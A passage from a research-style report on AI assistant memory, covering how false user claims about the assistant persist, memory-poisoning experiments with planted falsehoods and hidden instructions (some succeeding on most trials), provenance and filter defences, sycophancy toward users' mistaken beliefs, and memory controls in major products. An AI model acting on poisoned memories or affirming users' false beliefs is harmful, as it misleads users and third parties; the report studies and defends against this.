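This instruction would help with Orin, whose user wrote "I think you woke up last week", but not with the teacher, who expressed no doubt. The teacher's case needs another source of information. When Kwon gave three models a reliable staff directory to consult alongside the false note, they made no wrong decisions and did not have to refer any to a human. A model could similarly check a claim about email against a current tool list.

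### Why screening the text misses false statements

A program that screens new memories for dangerous content usually checks only their wording. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested such a program in August 2026 on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions whose answers appear in long chat histories. A model wrote 360 short, ordinary-sounding exchanges that gave wrong answers to 120 of the questions. In one, the user had 15 Spotify playlists instead of the correct 20. These false memories made up 1.2% of the memory store and lowered the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%.

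The memory system, Aegis, is a product of Karunanidhi's own company. It checks each new memory for malformed data, for secrets such as passwords and for hidden instructions, and a language model then examines the suspicious cases. Aegis stopped none of the 360 false memories. In its best configuration, it caught 83% of the hidden instructions in one collection and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless texts that contained suspicious words. The paper's abstract gives 1.5%, the figure for a version without the language model.

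Karunanidhi argues that a better screening program would fail too, because nothing in the sentence "You have 15 playlists" distinguishes it from a true one. To reject it, the program would have to know how many playlists the user has, in which case it would not need the memory.

Many claims about the model are easier to screen, because the program could compare them with the product's own settings and tool list.

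### Why the provenance ranking had no usable setting

Aegis also uses provenance when it chooses which memories to show the model. Leaving out some smaller terms, it gives each memory the score

score = *w*ₛ × similarity + *w*ₜ × trust,

where similarity measures how closely the memory matches the question. Trust depends only on where the memory came from. In the experiment it was 0.7 for the user's genuine conversations and 0 for text from untrusted sources, which included all the false memories. A trusted memory therefore ranks above an untrusted one only if the untrusted one's advantage in similarity is less than 0.7 × *w*ₜ/*w*ₛ. The false memories resembled the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32.

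| | Default setting | Stronger setting |
|---|---|---|
| *w*ₜ and *w*ₛ | 0.15 and 0.60 | 0.35 and 0.45 |
| Advantage in similarity that trust can outweigh | 0.175 | 0.544 |
| Correct answers with the false memories in the store | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| Correct answers with no false memories, when the true answers came from untrusted sources | not tested | 4.2% |

The default setting was too weak to make a difference, since 0.32 is well above 0.175. The stronger setting helped against the false memories, but only by excluding nearly everything from untrusted sources. When the true answers came from those sources, the system retrieved them for none of the 120 questions. With the trust term switched off, it answered 85.8% of the same questions correctly.

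Karunanidhi concludes that no value of the weight *w*ₜ would work, because the false memories' advantage is about as large as the ordinary differences in similarity between memories. Any weight that overcomes this advantage would also push useful text from untrusted sources far down the ranking. This conclusion rests on the formula and measurements at two settings, so an intermediate weight might do somewhat better than either. Karunanidhi proposes limiting how much of the retrieved text may come from untrusted sources, but has not built or tested such a limit.

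### What a record with provenance would contain

The following record is invented. It combines the usual provenance fields with others that a claim about the model needs.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Statement | The assistant sends the user's emails overnight. |
| Kind | Claim about the model's powers |
| Speaker | The user |
| Original words | "You send my emails overnight, so I'll leave this letter with you." |
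| Date and place | March 12, in the chat about the lab trip |
| Manner | Stated as a fact, not as a joke or fiction |
| Rewritten by | The memory model, on March 12 |
| Copied into | The June memory summary |
| Checked against | The tool list on December 5, which has no tool for sending email |
| Status | False in this account, so not for use in replies |
| Check again when | The user connects an email account, or the model or its tools change |

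The fields from "Speaker" to "Copied into" record provenance, and all of them could be accurate for a false statement. Only the "Checked against" field concerns whether the statement is true. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) makes the same distinction in its instructions to a model that traces memories to their source messages, describing the task as "source attribution, not truth verification".

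### How MemLineage follows derived entries

An entry's source is harder to establish when the system wrote it from other entries. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, describe a system that keeps a digitally signed record of each entry's writer, time and trust level, along with the earlier entries that influenced it. These earlier entries are its parents. The system gives each parent *p* of a new entry *c* a weight *w*(*p*, *c*) between 0 and 1 for how much it seems to have influenced the new text. It then sets the new entry's trust level to that of its least trustworthy influential parent:

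trust(*c*) = max { trust(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ* }.

Here trust level 0 means fully trusted, 3 means the text came from outside, and *τ* is the weight at which a parent starts to count. Suppose a summary draws on a user's message, with trust level 0 and weight 0.8, and on a web page, with trust level 3 and weight 0.6. If *τ* is 0.3, the summary gets trust level 3. The agent may still use it to answer questions, but not to justify a sensitive action such as a payment.

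Ouyang and Hou ran three kinds of scripted attack. Signatures alone stopped one of them, and the full system stopped all three. In a small test with a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex took the forbidden action in 5 of 20 trials without the defence and in none with it.

Repeated rewriting can weaken the recorded link between an entry and its source. In one simulation, the link's weight started at 0.9 and shrank by 30% with each further rewrite, reaching about 0.22 at the fifth. With the threshold *τ* at 0.3, the system would lose the link at that point, and by default it treats an entry with no influential parent as trusted. Ouyang and Hou note that a cautious operator can reverse this default, but doing so causes more false alarms.

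### What provenance rules cost six current models

Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, tested such rules on six models. Each model played an office assistant over 60 simulated sessions, reading documents, saving notes and carrying out requests such as paying an invoice. Some documents contained planted falsehoods or instructions, 150 for each model. In one version, the memory system showed the model each entry's source and trust level. In another, it also enforced rules that stopped an untrusted entry from starting an action without the user's approval. Separate runs without planted items measured how the rules affected ordinary work.

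| Model | Planted items that succeeded: no defence | Labels only | Enforced | Requests completed correctly without involving the user: no defence | Labels only | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
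| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Labels alone were enough for four of the models, a better result than Kwon got from "a user states". Labels may influence the newer models more, or the two tests may have presented the labels differently. Labels had little effect on Llama, so those that work in a product may stop working when it switches models.

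Every model ended at 86% under enforcement because of how Motwani designed the task. Each run had 105 requests with a known right answer, and these depended on 15 legitimate facts, such as a supplier's bank account, that came only from outside documents. Each fact required one exchange with the user, which accounts for the other 14% (15 of 105). The number of exchanges should therefore grow with the number of outside facts an assistant relies on, not with the number of requests.

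Labeling entries as trusted or untrusted without enforcing the labels led to repeated questions. The system merged the user's answers with untrusted notes on the same subject, labeled the result untrusted, and later let it expire. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku then asked again, so 42% to 52% of their questions were about something the user had already told them. Keeping trusted and untrusted entries separate solved this.

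The defence also removed some entries that were still needed, because untrusted entries expired after 20 sessions. Sonnet, Gemini and Llama lost no details without the defence, but with it they lacked the right detail for 1% to 4% of requests.

Source records helped most with repair. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that contained a planted item. Without source records, 67% to 93% of the planted items the models had saved remained in memory, compared with none when the records were used. Some legitimate notes would probably disappear too, because the system assigned the same source to everything a model wrote in a session after reading an outside document. The study did not measure how many.

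The five models other than Llama saved something from 12% of the bluntly worded planted documents but from 53% of the plainly worded ones. A sincere remark about the assistant is usually plainly worded, so a model's own filtering is unlikely to keep it out of memory.

### When the user is the one who is mistaken

All three systems treat the user as a trusted source. This makes sense for information about the user's bank account or diet. But a false belief about the assistant also comes from the user, so these defences would store it and then protect it.

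Motwani's rules would label the teacher's claim about email as trusted, give it no expiry date, and rank it above anything the assistant later read in the manufacturer's help pages, which count as outside documents. In all 990 cases where a trusted and an untrusted entry were both available and a model used one of them, it used the trusted one. Asking the teacher for confirmation would not help, because the teacher, unlike the simulated user, does not know the right answer, and the system would store the reply as another trusted statement.

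Aegis would make a similar mistake. At its stronger setting, it would rank a help page passage above the teacher's remark only if the passage's score for matching the question were more than 0.544 higher. MemLineage gives a user's message trust level 0, the highest, and would give every summary written from it the same level. The entry "The assistant is Orin, who awakened in March" would have that level of trust and a complete, signed history.

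The remedy is to make a source's authority depend on the subject in question. Ouyang and Hou already do this for actions: a trusted bill or a new request from the user may determine who receives a payment, but a to-do note from outside may not. A similar rule could make the user the authority on their own life and wishes, and the tool list the authority on what the assistant can do. No source would have authority on claims about consciousness, so the system would never save them as facts.

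MemLineage's graph could also track unchecked claims about the model. If the system marked "you woke up last week" as one, the same formula would apply that mark to every summary and merged entry that relied on it. Nobody appears to have tested either adaptation.

### Expiry dates and rechecking

An expiry date works best for a claim that the user has forgotten or made as a joke. If the teacher still believes that the assistant sends email, the next conversation after the entry expires will probably produce the same one. A date is also a poor guide to when a claim about the model will become true or false, since an upgrade can come the day after the product saves the entry or months later.

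A better design rechecks the entry when something it depends on changes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemShift* with simulated records of a person's life. The memory held conclusions such as a list of "important contacts", based on the person's own definition of the term. Each conclusion had a key that briefly recorded the definition, the source data and the model that wrote the conclusion. When anything in the key changed, the system worked out the conclusion again.

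Detecting a change helped only if the system could then find the right answer. After some definitions changed, a memory system that never detected the changes got about 7.5% of the affected conclusions right. A system that detected nearly every change and used the small model Qwen3.5-9B to redo the work got about 6.7% right. Ordinary software that recalculated the answers got nearly all of them right. Stronger models did better than Qwen3.5-9B, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 92% across the three kinds of change when it could read every relevant record.

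Recalculating most claims about the model takes only a simple lookup. When the teacher connects or disconnects an email account, software can read the permissions and update the entry without using a language model.

The key has to cover everything that could make the claim true or false. When Xu and colleagues built keys only from the records that the model had cited, the system missed 32% of the changed items after a redefinition, mostly because relevant records appeared later. Similarly, a key that pointed only to the teacher's original message would miss a newly connected email account. Keys also need to be exported with the memory. When memory was exported without its keys, the receiving system detected no later changes, and the same could happen when someone imports ChatGPT's memories into Gemini.

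Changing the model calls for particular care because it can make stored entries about the assistant's name, version or abilities false. When Xu and colleagues switched models, at least 97% of the previously correct answers stayed correct, but that was because the facts were about a person and had not changed.

### Why deleting one entry is not enough

Stored memories lead to new ones, so a false entry usually has copies. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a test in which a memory tool wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversational turns, using earlier memories to write later ones.

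In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured what survives a deletion. They gave an agent an invented secret, had the system write a summary that included it, and deleted the original message. A single question then recovered the secret from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in about two-thirds of cases. An otherwise identical agent that had never received the secret revealed it in none. When the secret survived only as parts in separate records, along with a rule for joining them, three models reassembled it in 62% to 99% of cases.

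Removing or rebuilding every summary that came from the deleted message reduced recovery of the secret to zero in these tests, which had perfect records of where each summary came from. A filter that stopped the agent from saving the secret again left existing copies in memory. It also matched only the exact text, so it would miss a reworded copy.

In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose a safe order for repairing stored memory. Their system first stops using everything derived from the faulty item, then rebuilds what it can, and returns to use only the versions that pass a check. It responds to deletions, corrections and changes to tools. After such events, six existing memory systems left 70% to 94% of the affected items in use. MemoRepair left none, which follows from its design as long as it has a complete record of which items were derived from which. However, it also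 lost memory, restoring only 5% to 45% of the items it might have rebuilt.

Repairing a false claim is easier than erasing a secret in one respect, because copies of the claim don't all have to be deleted. *Forget the Lineage* reports that version 2.2.1 of mem0 copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table. That copy is a leak if the text is secret, but a false claim stored there does no harm unless it reaches the model again, and an auditor may want to read it. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, a system that keeps old versions for auditing and leaves them out of normal searches.

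### Repairing the Orin entry

If the original chat is left as it is, the next summary may bring the false claim back. Deleting the chat is the surest solution, but the user would lose everything else in it. A correction in the same chat may be enough. When Kwon put an outdated statement about Alice and its correction in one conversation, mem0 and LangMem both stored the corrected version. When the correction was missing from that conversation, both kept the outdated claim in all four tests, and an agent relying on it wrongly granted 69% to 75% of requests. If a product doesn't use the assistant's replies to create memories, the correction has to appear in one of the user's messages.

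For Orin, the complete repair could look like this:

| Text | Repair |
|---|---|
| March message: "I think you woke up last week, I'll call you Orin." | Keep the message, and add a correction or mark the part about waking up as unsuitable for memory. |
| March entry: The user believes the assistant woke up in mid-March and calls it Orin. | Replace it with "The user likes to call the assistant Orin." |
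| May entry: The assistant's name is Orin. | Delete it, since the new entry covers the nickname. |
| June summary: The user often talks with Orin, an assistant that awakened in March. | Write the summary again from the corrected entries and the rest of the chats. |
| August entry: The assistant is Orin, who awakened in March. | Delete it. |

Rebuilding the June summary matters because it may contain other things the user wants to keep. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) points out that, without rebuilding, removing one message can mean deleting every summary that drew on it.

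The new entry, "The user likes to call the assistant Orin", describes the user's own preference, on which the user is the right authority. The assistant can still answer to the name. The entry does not mention or imply an awakening, so a later rewrite is less likely to elaborate on one. A careless rewrite could still shorten the entry to "The assistant is Orin", so the record should mark the name as a preference.

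The repair could instead have kept "The user believes the assistant woke up in March", which is accurate if the user still thinks so. But the entries in *PersistBench* also recorded users' mistaken beliefs, and the models often went along with them. Keeping the belief would make sense only if a later reply needed it, for example to respond carefully to a user distressed about the assistant being switched off, and the assistant doesn't need it to use a nickname.

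## Limiting how entries are used, and the cost to personalization

Even when a false entry remains in memory, the product can limit its influence each time it builds the context for a reply. It can leave out entries that are irrelevant to the question, label the rest as the user's statements, rank them below the product's own facts about the model, and instruct the model not to treat the user's beliefs as facts.

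```
FACTS ABOUT THE ASSISTANT (from the product's settings, December 5)
In this account the assistant can read files. It cannot send email.

WHAT THE USER HAS SAID
The user has said, and nobody has checked, that the assistant
sends their emails overnight.

When using memory entries, the assistant should accept what the user says about their own life and tastes. For what the assistant is or can do, it should rely on the facts above.

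NEW QUESTION
Did the letter to the parents go out last night?
```

Controls like these can also stop a model from using entries that would have helped. Researchers have measured this effect, but only with entries about users.

### What relevance filters cost

Pulipaka and colleagues tried two filters on five models. Besides the sycophancy cases, they used a set of questions where personal details can intrude on an unrelated subject. For example, a user who once nearly drowned asks for deep-sea documentaries, and the model warns about the user's fear of deep water. They also used a set where a good reply depends on the stored details.

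One filter turns each entry and the question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and admits only entries whose similarity to the question exceeds a threshold. The other has a second model, GPT-OSS-20B, choose the entries. The table gives average failure rates.

| Filter | Intrusion of unrelated details | Sycophancy | Failure to use helpful entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold of 0 | 50% | 88% | 20% |
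| Similarity threshold of 60% | 0% | 14% | 97% |
| No second model | 50% | not given as an average | 19% |
| Second model chooses | 31% | nearly unchanged | 27% |

The 60% threshold made the assistant safer mainly by leaving it almost no memory to use. The scoring behind the 97% figure was also strict, because a reply failed if it missed any relevant entry, and 65 of the 100 cases in that set required several facts.

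The second model reduced personalization much less but barely reduced sycophancy, which stayed between 48% and 98% depending on the model. This is probably because a mistaken belief about motor oil is relevant to a question about oil changes, so a filter that checks only relevance lets it through. Similarly, the entry about overnight email looks most relevant when the teacher asks about the letter, so the filter would let it through when it does harm. The filter might well remove the entry when the teacher asks why soap removes grease, but the entry is harmless there.

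*MemAdapter* (2026) addresses this by assessing how much a memory should influence the current task. The same memory can be a proper basis for a personal recommendation but not for overriding evidence in another task. The system evaluates each retrieved memory under alternative tasks to find where it could mislead.

### Whether a better filter avoids the trade-off

A trained filter can do better than a fixed threshold. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, built MemGate, a small program that sits between the memory store and the model. If *q* is the list of numbers for the question and *v* the list for a memory, MemGate computes a third list, *g*, of weights between 0 and 1, and scores the memory as

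score = *q* · (*v* ⊙ *g*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*v* ⊙ *g*‖),

where ⊙ multiplies matching numbers and ‖ ‖ is a list's length as a vector. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary similarity. The weights depend on both the question and the memory, so MemGate can discount a misleading resemblance in one case and keep it in another. It learned them from 1,640 invented examples, each with a question, a suitable memory and an unsuitable one.

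On OpenClaw running GPT-4o-mini, MemGate cut the intrusion of unrelated details from 27.0% to 3.5%. It also reduced failures to use helpful memories from 14.3% to 6.7%, whereas the strict threshold had increased them sharply. MemGate reorders the candidates and passes on the best few, so removing a distracting memory can make room for a useful one. Sycophancy fell but stayed slightly above its level without memory.

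Simpler fixes still involve a trade-off between reducing over-personalization and preserving recall. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,700 test questions to detect over-personalization, which includes sycophancy, needless personal references and near-identical answers to different questions. Adding memory lowered models' scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. The researchers then tried five ways of checking or condensing memories before the model used them. The most effective methods raised scores by up to 20% but lowered results on a separate recall test by up to 8.5%. The methods that preserved recall raised *OP-Bench* scores by at most 6.7%.

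Hu and colleagues also measured attention, the weights a model uses to combine information from different parts of its context. Per word, stored memories received more than twice as much attention as the user's question. Attention is only a rough guide to influence, but the finding suggests that models don't treat memories as background information.

### Instructions to be careful

The simplest control is an instruction telling the model to use memory with care. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested one on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In one test question, the model must say whether the Great Wall is visible from space when its memory includes the user's remark that their school taught that it is. When a memory conflicted with evidence and the model had the whole conversation in its context, the instruction raised accuracy by 31.6 points. But it lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points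 on questions where the model should have personalized its answer. Averaged over all the tasks, the instruction helped in one setup and hurt slightly to moderately in the three that used memory software.

Asking the model "Are you sure?" was worse, with average accuracy falling by 10 to 28 points. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the question reinforced answers that memory had shaped. A teacher who doubts the assistant's report that the letter went out may therefore learn little by asking again.

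Pulipaka and colleagues compared longer instructions on 50 cases of each kind. Their permissive prompt tells the model to personalize every reply, and their restrictive prompt tells it to ignore all memories unless one is strictly necessary. The two prompts produced opposite extremes, and the restrictive one reduced both harmful and helpful uses.

An optimization program produced a third prompt by repeatedly revising the instructions based on models' answers and the judge's reasons for marking them down. Under this prompt, the model must separate memories that are directly relevant from those that should affect only its tone and those it should ignore. It must also "never treat the user's subjective beliefs, preferences, or controversial opinions as factual truth". Any other prompt in the comparison that had fewer sycophancy failures also missed helpful memories more often. However, most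 of the improvement came from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick remained highly sycophantic.

Even the optimized prompt might not help the teacher. The entry "The assistant sends the user's emails overnight" is directly relevant to the question about the letter, so the prompt favors using it. The entry is also worded as a fact rather than a subjective belief, and an instruction about beliefs can work only if the model can tell which entries are beliefs.

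### Labels that say what an entry is

In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026) supplied that missing information. In one version, software put a label before every memory, such as "This records a belief the user holds, not an established fact". In another, called a Router Gate, a model also decided whether the question called for an objective or a personal answer. A fixed table then determined whether the memory was kept unchanged, labeled or dropped.

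The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on the MemSyco-Bench questions, averaged over three AI judges. Accuracy covers five kinds of task, including some that require the model to use memory.

| Treatment of memories | Sycophancy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 57% | 36% |
| All labeled | 66% | 47% |
| Kept, labeled or dropped by the gate | 36% | 44% |
| Left unchanged, with a caution instruction | 28% | 34% |
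| All removed | 12% | 14% |

The first row covers all 1,550 questions and the others a sample of 250, so small differences from that row mean little. The gate's results look best because it avoided much of the sycophancy without the large loss of accuracy that came from removing everything. But these results are for Llama, and the gate helped less on Phi-3.5 Mini, where it reduced sycophancy only from 82% to 72%, the same result as labeling every memory. The judges also disagreed about what counts as sycophancy, and one marked an answer as sycophantic even though it correctly said that camels' humps store fat, not water.

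This test used four small open models, and the newer models in Motwani's experiment responded much more strongly to labels. The label's wording also matters, and Kwon's results suggest that it should express doubt as well as name the speaker.

A label can't restore what the memory system left out. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy in models with memory systems than in models that read the earlier chats, and traced much of the increase to the step that extracts memories. One remedy it proposes is to include the assistant's side of the conversation. For a claim about the model, this would preserve the assistant's corrections, but also any reply that wrongly agreed with the user.

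### Ranking the product's facts above the user's remarks

A model can still answer incorrectly when its context contains the correct fact alongside a false entry. Xiang and colleagues studied cases in which the memory store held both the correct evidence and a conflicting user memory. When the memory software retrieved the evidence alone, Qwen3-8B answered 70% of questions correctly, though there were only about ten such cases. When the software retrieved both, accuracy was 36%.

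Kwon got a much better result with a reliable staff directory, which eliminated wrong decisions in three models. The two studies used different models, but they also presented the evidence differently. MemSyco-Bench supplied it as one more retrieved memory, whereas Kwon's directory was a separate source with obvious authority. This is a reason to keep the product's facts about the model in their own part of the system prompt, and to move the user's entries out of the system prompt or at least under a separate heading.

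As with provenance, whether the product's text or the user's takes priority should depend on the subject. If the product's text always took priority, a default such as "write in a formal tone" would override a teacher's preference for short, chatty answers.

### A filter for claims about the model alone

A filter could also block only claims about the model and keep every entry about the user. Nobody appears to have tested such a filter, but it would probably harm personalization less, because most helpful memories concern the user's diet, work or plans. The product can also replace a blocked claim about its tools with its own facts.

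If, for example, 2% of the requests that need memory depend on a claim about the model, a filter that blocked all such claims and nothing else could spoil at most that 2%. By comparison, the strict similarity threshold in the *PersistBench* test raised the failure rate among cases that needed memory by 77 percentage points.

A real filter would make mistakes, and these could harm personalization more than the intended blocking does. If it wrongly blocked 5% of entries about the user, a request that needed three of them would be missing at least one about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). Saving claims about the model in a separate field could reduce such errors.

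Another drawback is that blocking the entry doesn't remove the assumption in the teacher's question that the assistant can send email. A model with the entry can explain the misunderstanding, and might also point out that earlier letters were never sent. A model without it may treat the question as a slip. For a belief that the user still holds, a labeled entry beside the correct fact could therefore be more useful than no entry. A fair test would compare both designs on false claims about the model and on ordinary requests that need memory.

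### What users gain from memory

OpenAI illustrates the benefit of memory with an underwater photographer who asks what to buy for automatic flash control. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list and leaves the user to check which parts are compatible. With memory, it names a trigger that suits the user's camera, housing and flash. In another example, ChatGPT plans a trip to Singapore around the user's interest in wildlife photography and need for strong air conditioning.

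OpenAI measured progress with questions of this kind, and Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the results for the 2025 and 2026 systems.

| What OpenAI measured | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate as time passes | 52.2% | 75.1% |

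These gains are large, and a crude filter could undo them. But the comparison covers only two memory systems, so it doesn't show how much better either is than no memory. The recall test also rewards using relevant context correctly, so it is a poor test of whether a model disregards entries when it should. None of OpenAI's examples depends on a claim about ChatGPT, so a filter aimed only at such claims would let through the camera, the hotel preferences and the user's home town.

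### Attachment to a name or a voice

Some users value the assistant's personality as well as its recall. They may have given it a name, a dry sense of humor or a part in a long-running story. OpenAI's figures don't cover this kind of personalization, and the clearest sign of its importance is how people react when it changes. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and some described losing a companion. Within days, the company restored the older model for paying customers. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) observes that even subtle changes to a chatbot's tone or memory can trigger a backlash. When OpenAI changed the default model in May 2026, it let paying users keep the previous one for a while.

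Such reactions are better evidence of attachment than of benefit. People can be attached to something that harms them, as some participants in Moore and colleagues' study were. But many people who miss a familiar voice have no false belief about it, and a repair that removes the voice along with the error deprives them of it because of someone else's mistake.

### Whether to correct a persona that an adult has chosen

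There is a good case for leaving personas alone when users have chosen them. Readers of a novel aren't reminded on every page that the characters are invented, and an adult who asks an assistant to play a sea captain can reasonably expect the same treatment. Corrections would often reach people who aren't mistaken, because a memory store may not record whether a remark was part of a game. The company also has commercial and legal reasons to prefer some descriptions of its product, so there is reason to be cautious about letting it decide what its customers may believe.

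Those who favor correction can answer that a choice deserves respect partly because the person knows what they are choosing. Someone who thinks a persona can alert OpenAI's staff hasn't chosen to go without help. A user can also come to believe what began as a game, as the fiction writer in Moore and colleagues' logs did, and memory makes this easier by bringing the persona into unrelated conversations. Other people may be harmed too, such as the parents who never receive the teacher's letter and didn't agree to any persona.

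A defender of personas can accept all of this and still object to losing the captain persona. The argument about the letter justifies correcting the claim about email, but not changing the assistant's name or voice. Correcting the claim and keeping the persona can settle most of the dispute, since few users need a false claim about email to enjoy a story.

Cases are harder when the unsupported claim is what attracts the user. A user may value Orin because Orin "awakened", and would notice if the assistant stopped affirming it. The product can stop asserting the awakening as fact, keep the name and the warmth, and answer honestly whenever the user sincerely asks. Anthropic's rule on Claude's personas follows the same principle. The product shouldn't flatly deny consciousness, because that would also go beyond the evidence. Some users would still feel a loss, but it seems justified because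 the product would otherwise keep giving the belief false support.

### Keeping the style without the premise

In practice, the product has to separate what an entry asks the assistant to sound like from what it implies is true.

| Entry | Style to keep | Premise not to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant is Orin, who awakened in March. | Answers to Orin | That an awakening took place |
| The assistant is Captain Vale, who guards the northern lighthouse. | Speaks as the captain in the novel | That it can watch for real ships |
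| The assistant is the user's doctor friend and never sugar-coats things. | Gives blunt answers | That it has a medical license |
| The assistant never forgets anything the user tells it. | Refers to earlier chats when useful | That its memory is complete |

The two parts can't always be separated, because a request for a particular voice can contribute to persona drift. Entries about personality can also affect an agent's actions. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, stored traits such as impatience led agents to choose less safe settings for unrelated tools, and the average failure rate rose from 5.1% without memory to more than 50%. Those entries described the user, but a persona such as "Orin hates fuss" might have a similar effect.

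An ablation test can show whether a persona entry changes more than style, as long as the auditor ignores differences in names, jokes and tone. An assistant playing Captain Vale may call the teacher "shipmate", but its list of things to do before the trip should still include sending the letter, and it should still ask permission before deleting a file whenever it would without the persona.

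## Letting users see and correct what is stored

A user can fix a false memory entry without waiting for an audit, provided they can find it and know it is false. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let people read and edit at least part of the memory these systems store. This helps someone who has changed their mind or who notices that the system saved a joke as a fact, but it helps much less when the user still believes the entry.

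### What ChatGPT shows

OpenAI's current help page says users can change the memory summary by typing a correction into a text field, or by highlighting a passage and correcting it. They can also choose "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but doesn't delete the chat, file or email that the information came from. If the information is a false claim about the model, ChatGPT could stop mentioning the claim but still act on it. For example, it might stop telling the teacher about overnight email and still leave "send the letter" off a list of things to do.

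When ChatGPT uses personal context, a list called Sources may appear below the reply. It can include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected emails. Depending on the source, the user can open, correct or delete it, or mark it as not relevant. OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor that shaped the reply. The summary can also omit details that seem less relevant or unsuitable, or that come from sources ChatGPT doesn't display individually.

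Temporary chats don't add to memory. Before starting one, the user chooses whether it can use existing memories, custom instructions and plugins. The "Unpersonalized" option excludes all three. If the user saves a temporary chat, it becomes a regular chat and can then add to memory.

### Claude and Gemini

Users can edit the topics on Claude's memory page. They can also tell Claude in a chat to change or forget something, and Anthropic says that update applies from the next conversation. Claude links to any old chat it draws on. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* points out that searching old chats has its own switch, so a user who wants Claude to stop using past conversations has to check both that setting and the memory setting.

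Google's older help page for Gemini explains how to edit or delete saved information one item at a time. The label "Your saved info" usually appears under replies that used it, though Google says Gemini may show the label by mistake. According to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026), users can also ask Gemini whether it used any past chats. The answer is the model's own account of what it did, which is weaker evidence than a record kept by the software.

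| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to read what is stored | Memory summary, and the older list of saved memories where available | Topics, in the memory settings | Saved information, and the memory summary where available |
| Signs that a reply used memory | Sources list | Links to past chats | "Your saved info" label |
| Chat that adds nothing to memory | Temporary chat | Incognito chat | Temporary chat |
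| What can remain after the user deletes a chat | A saved memory created from it | Memory entries created from it | The same information in a connected app |

### How much the displays leave out

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft Copilot and the companion app Replika in June and July 2026. They invented two users with unusual personal details that a model could not guess, and disclosed these details to each assistant over many conversations. They then questioned the assistants in several ways to find out what each had stored. On average, the memory visible to users contained about 20% fewer details than the assistants had stored.

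Deletion greatly reduced what the assistants revealed, but all five still disclosed some details afterward. Anthropic has since redesigned Claude's memory page and Google has added Gemini's summary, so the figures may be out of date for both. The details all described the invented users, so the hidden share could differ for claims about the model.

### Removing one false claim from ChatGPT

Suppose the teacher discovers that none of the letters to parents ever went out, and wants ChatGPT to stop acting as if it sends email overnight. OpenAI advises users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, then to remove it from every other source where it appears. Its list of sources leaves out custom instructions, although the same page says that memory can draw on them. A thorough removal would go like this:

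1. Open Sources under the reply that reported the letter as sent, and write down what it lists. This is easier before anything has been deleted.
2. Delete the saved memory "The assistant sends the user's emails overnight", along with any entry that implies the same thing.
3. Read the custom instructions for lines such as "Finish letters by evening so that you can send them."
4. Correct the memory summary to say that the assistant cannot send email in this account. A correction is safer here than "Don't mention this again".
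5. Find the March chat about the lab trip and any later chats that assume the letters went out, including archived ones. Copy anything worth keeping, then delete them.
6. Check the files in ChatGPT's Library. A page of notes called "How I use ChatGPT" could repeat the claim.
7. If ChatGPT can read the teacher's Gmail, look for messages that make the claim, such as one telling a colleague that ChatGPT sends the letters. Delete them or disconnect Gmail. Disconnecting stops future access but leaves old chats that already used the messages.
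8. Allow time for the changes to take effect, then open a new regular chat and ask, "What do I still have to do before the trip?"

Asking "Do you still send my emails overnight?" in the last step would put the false claim into a new chat, where the memory system could find it again. An unpersonalized chat wouldn't work for this test, because it would seem free of the claim whether or not the removal had worked.

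Turning memory off and on again does not reliably remove a false belief, because the old chats stay in the user's history and ChatGPT may create new memories from them once memory is back on. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging, but says ChatGPT no longer uses deleted memories for personalization.

In Claude, the teacher would have to delete both the topic and the old chat. Deleting the chat leaves the entries made from it, and Claude could still find the claim by searching if the chat remained. Gemini users face a similar problem with connected apps, since Google says they may also need to delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app.

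### What people do when they want an assistant to forget

Few users are likely to work through eight steps. In *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), 15 people who had previously wanted an AI to forget something used a test chatbot with 12 saved memories and eight old conversations. The researchers gave each person a fictional problem based on that person's own experience and asked them to imagine that they didn't want the chatbot to keep the details, but didn't tell them which controls to use.

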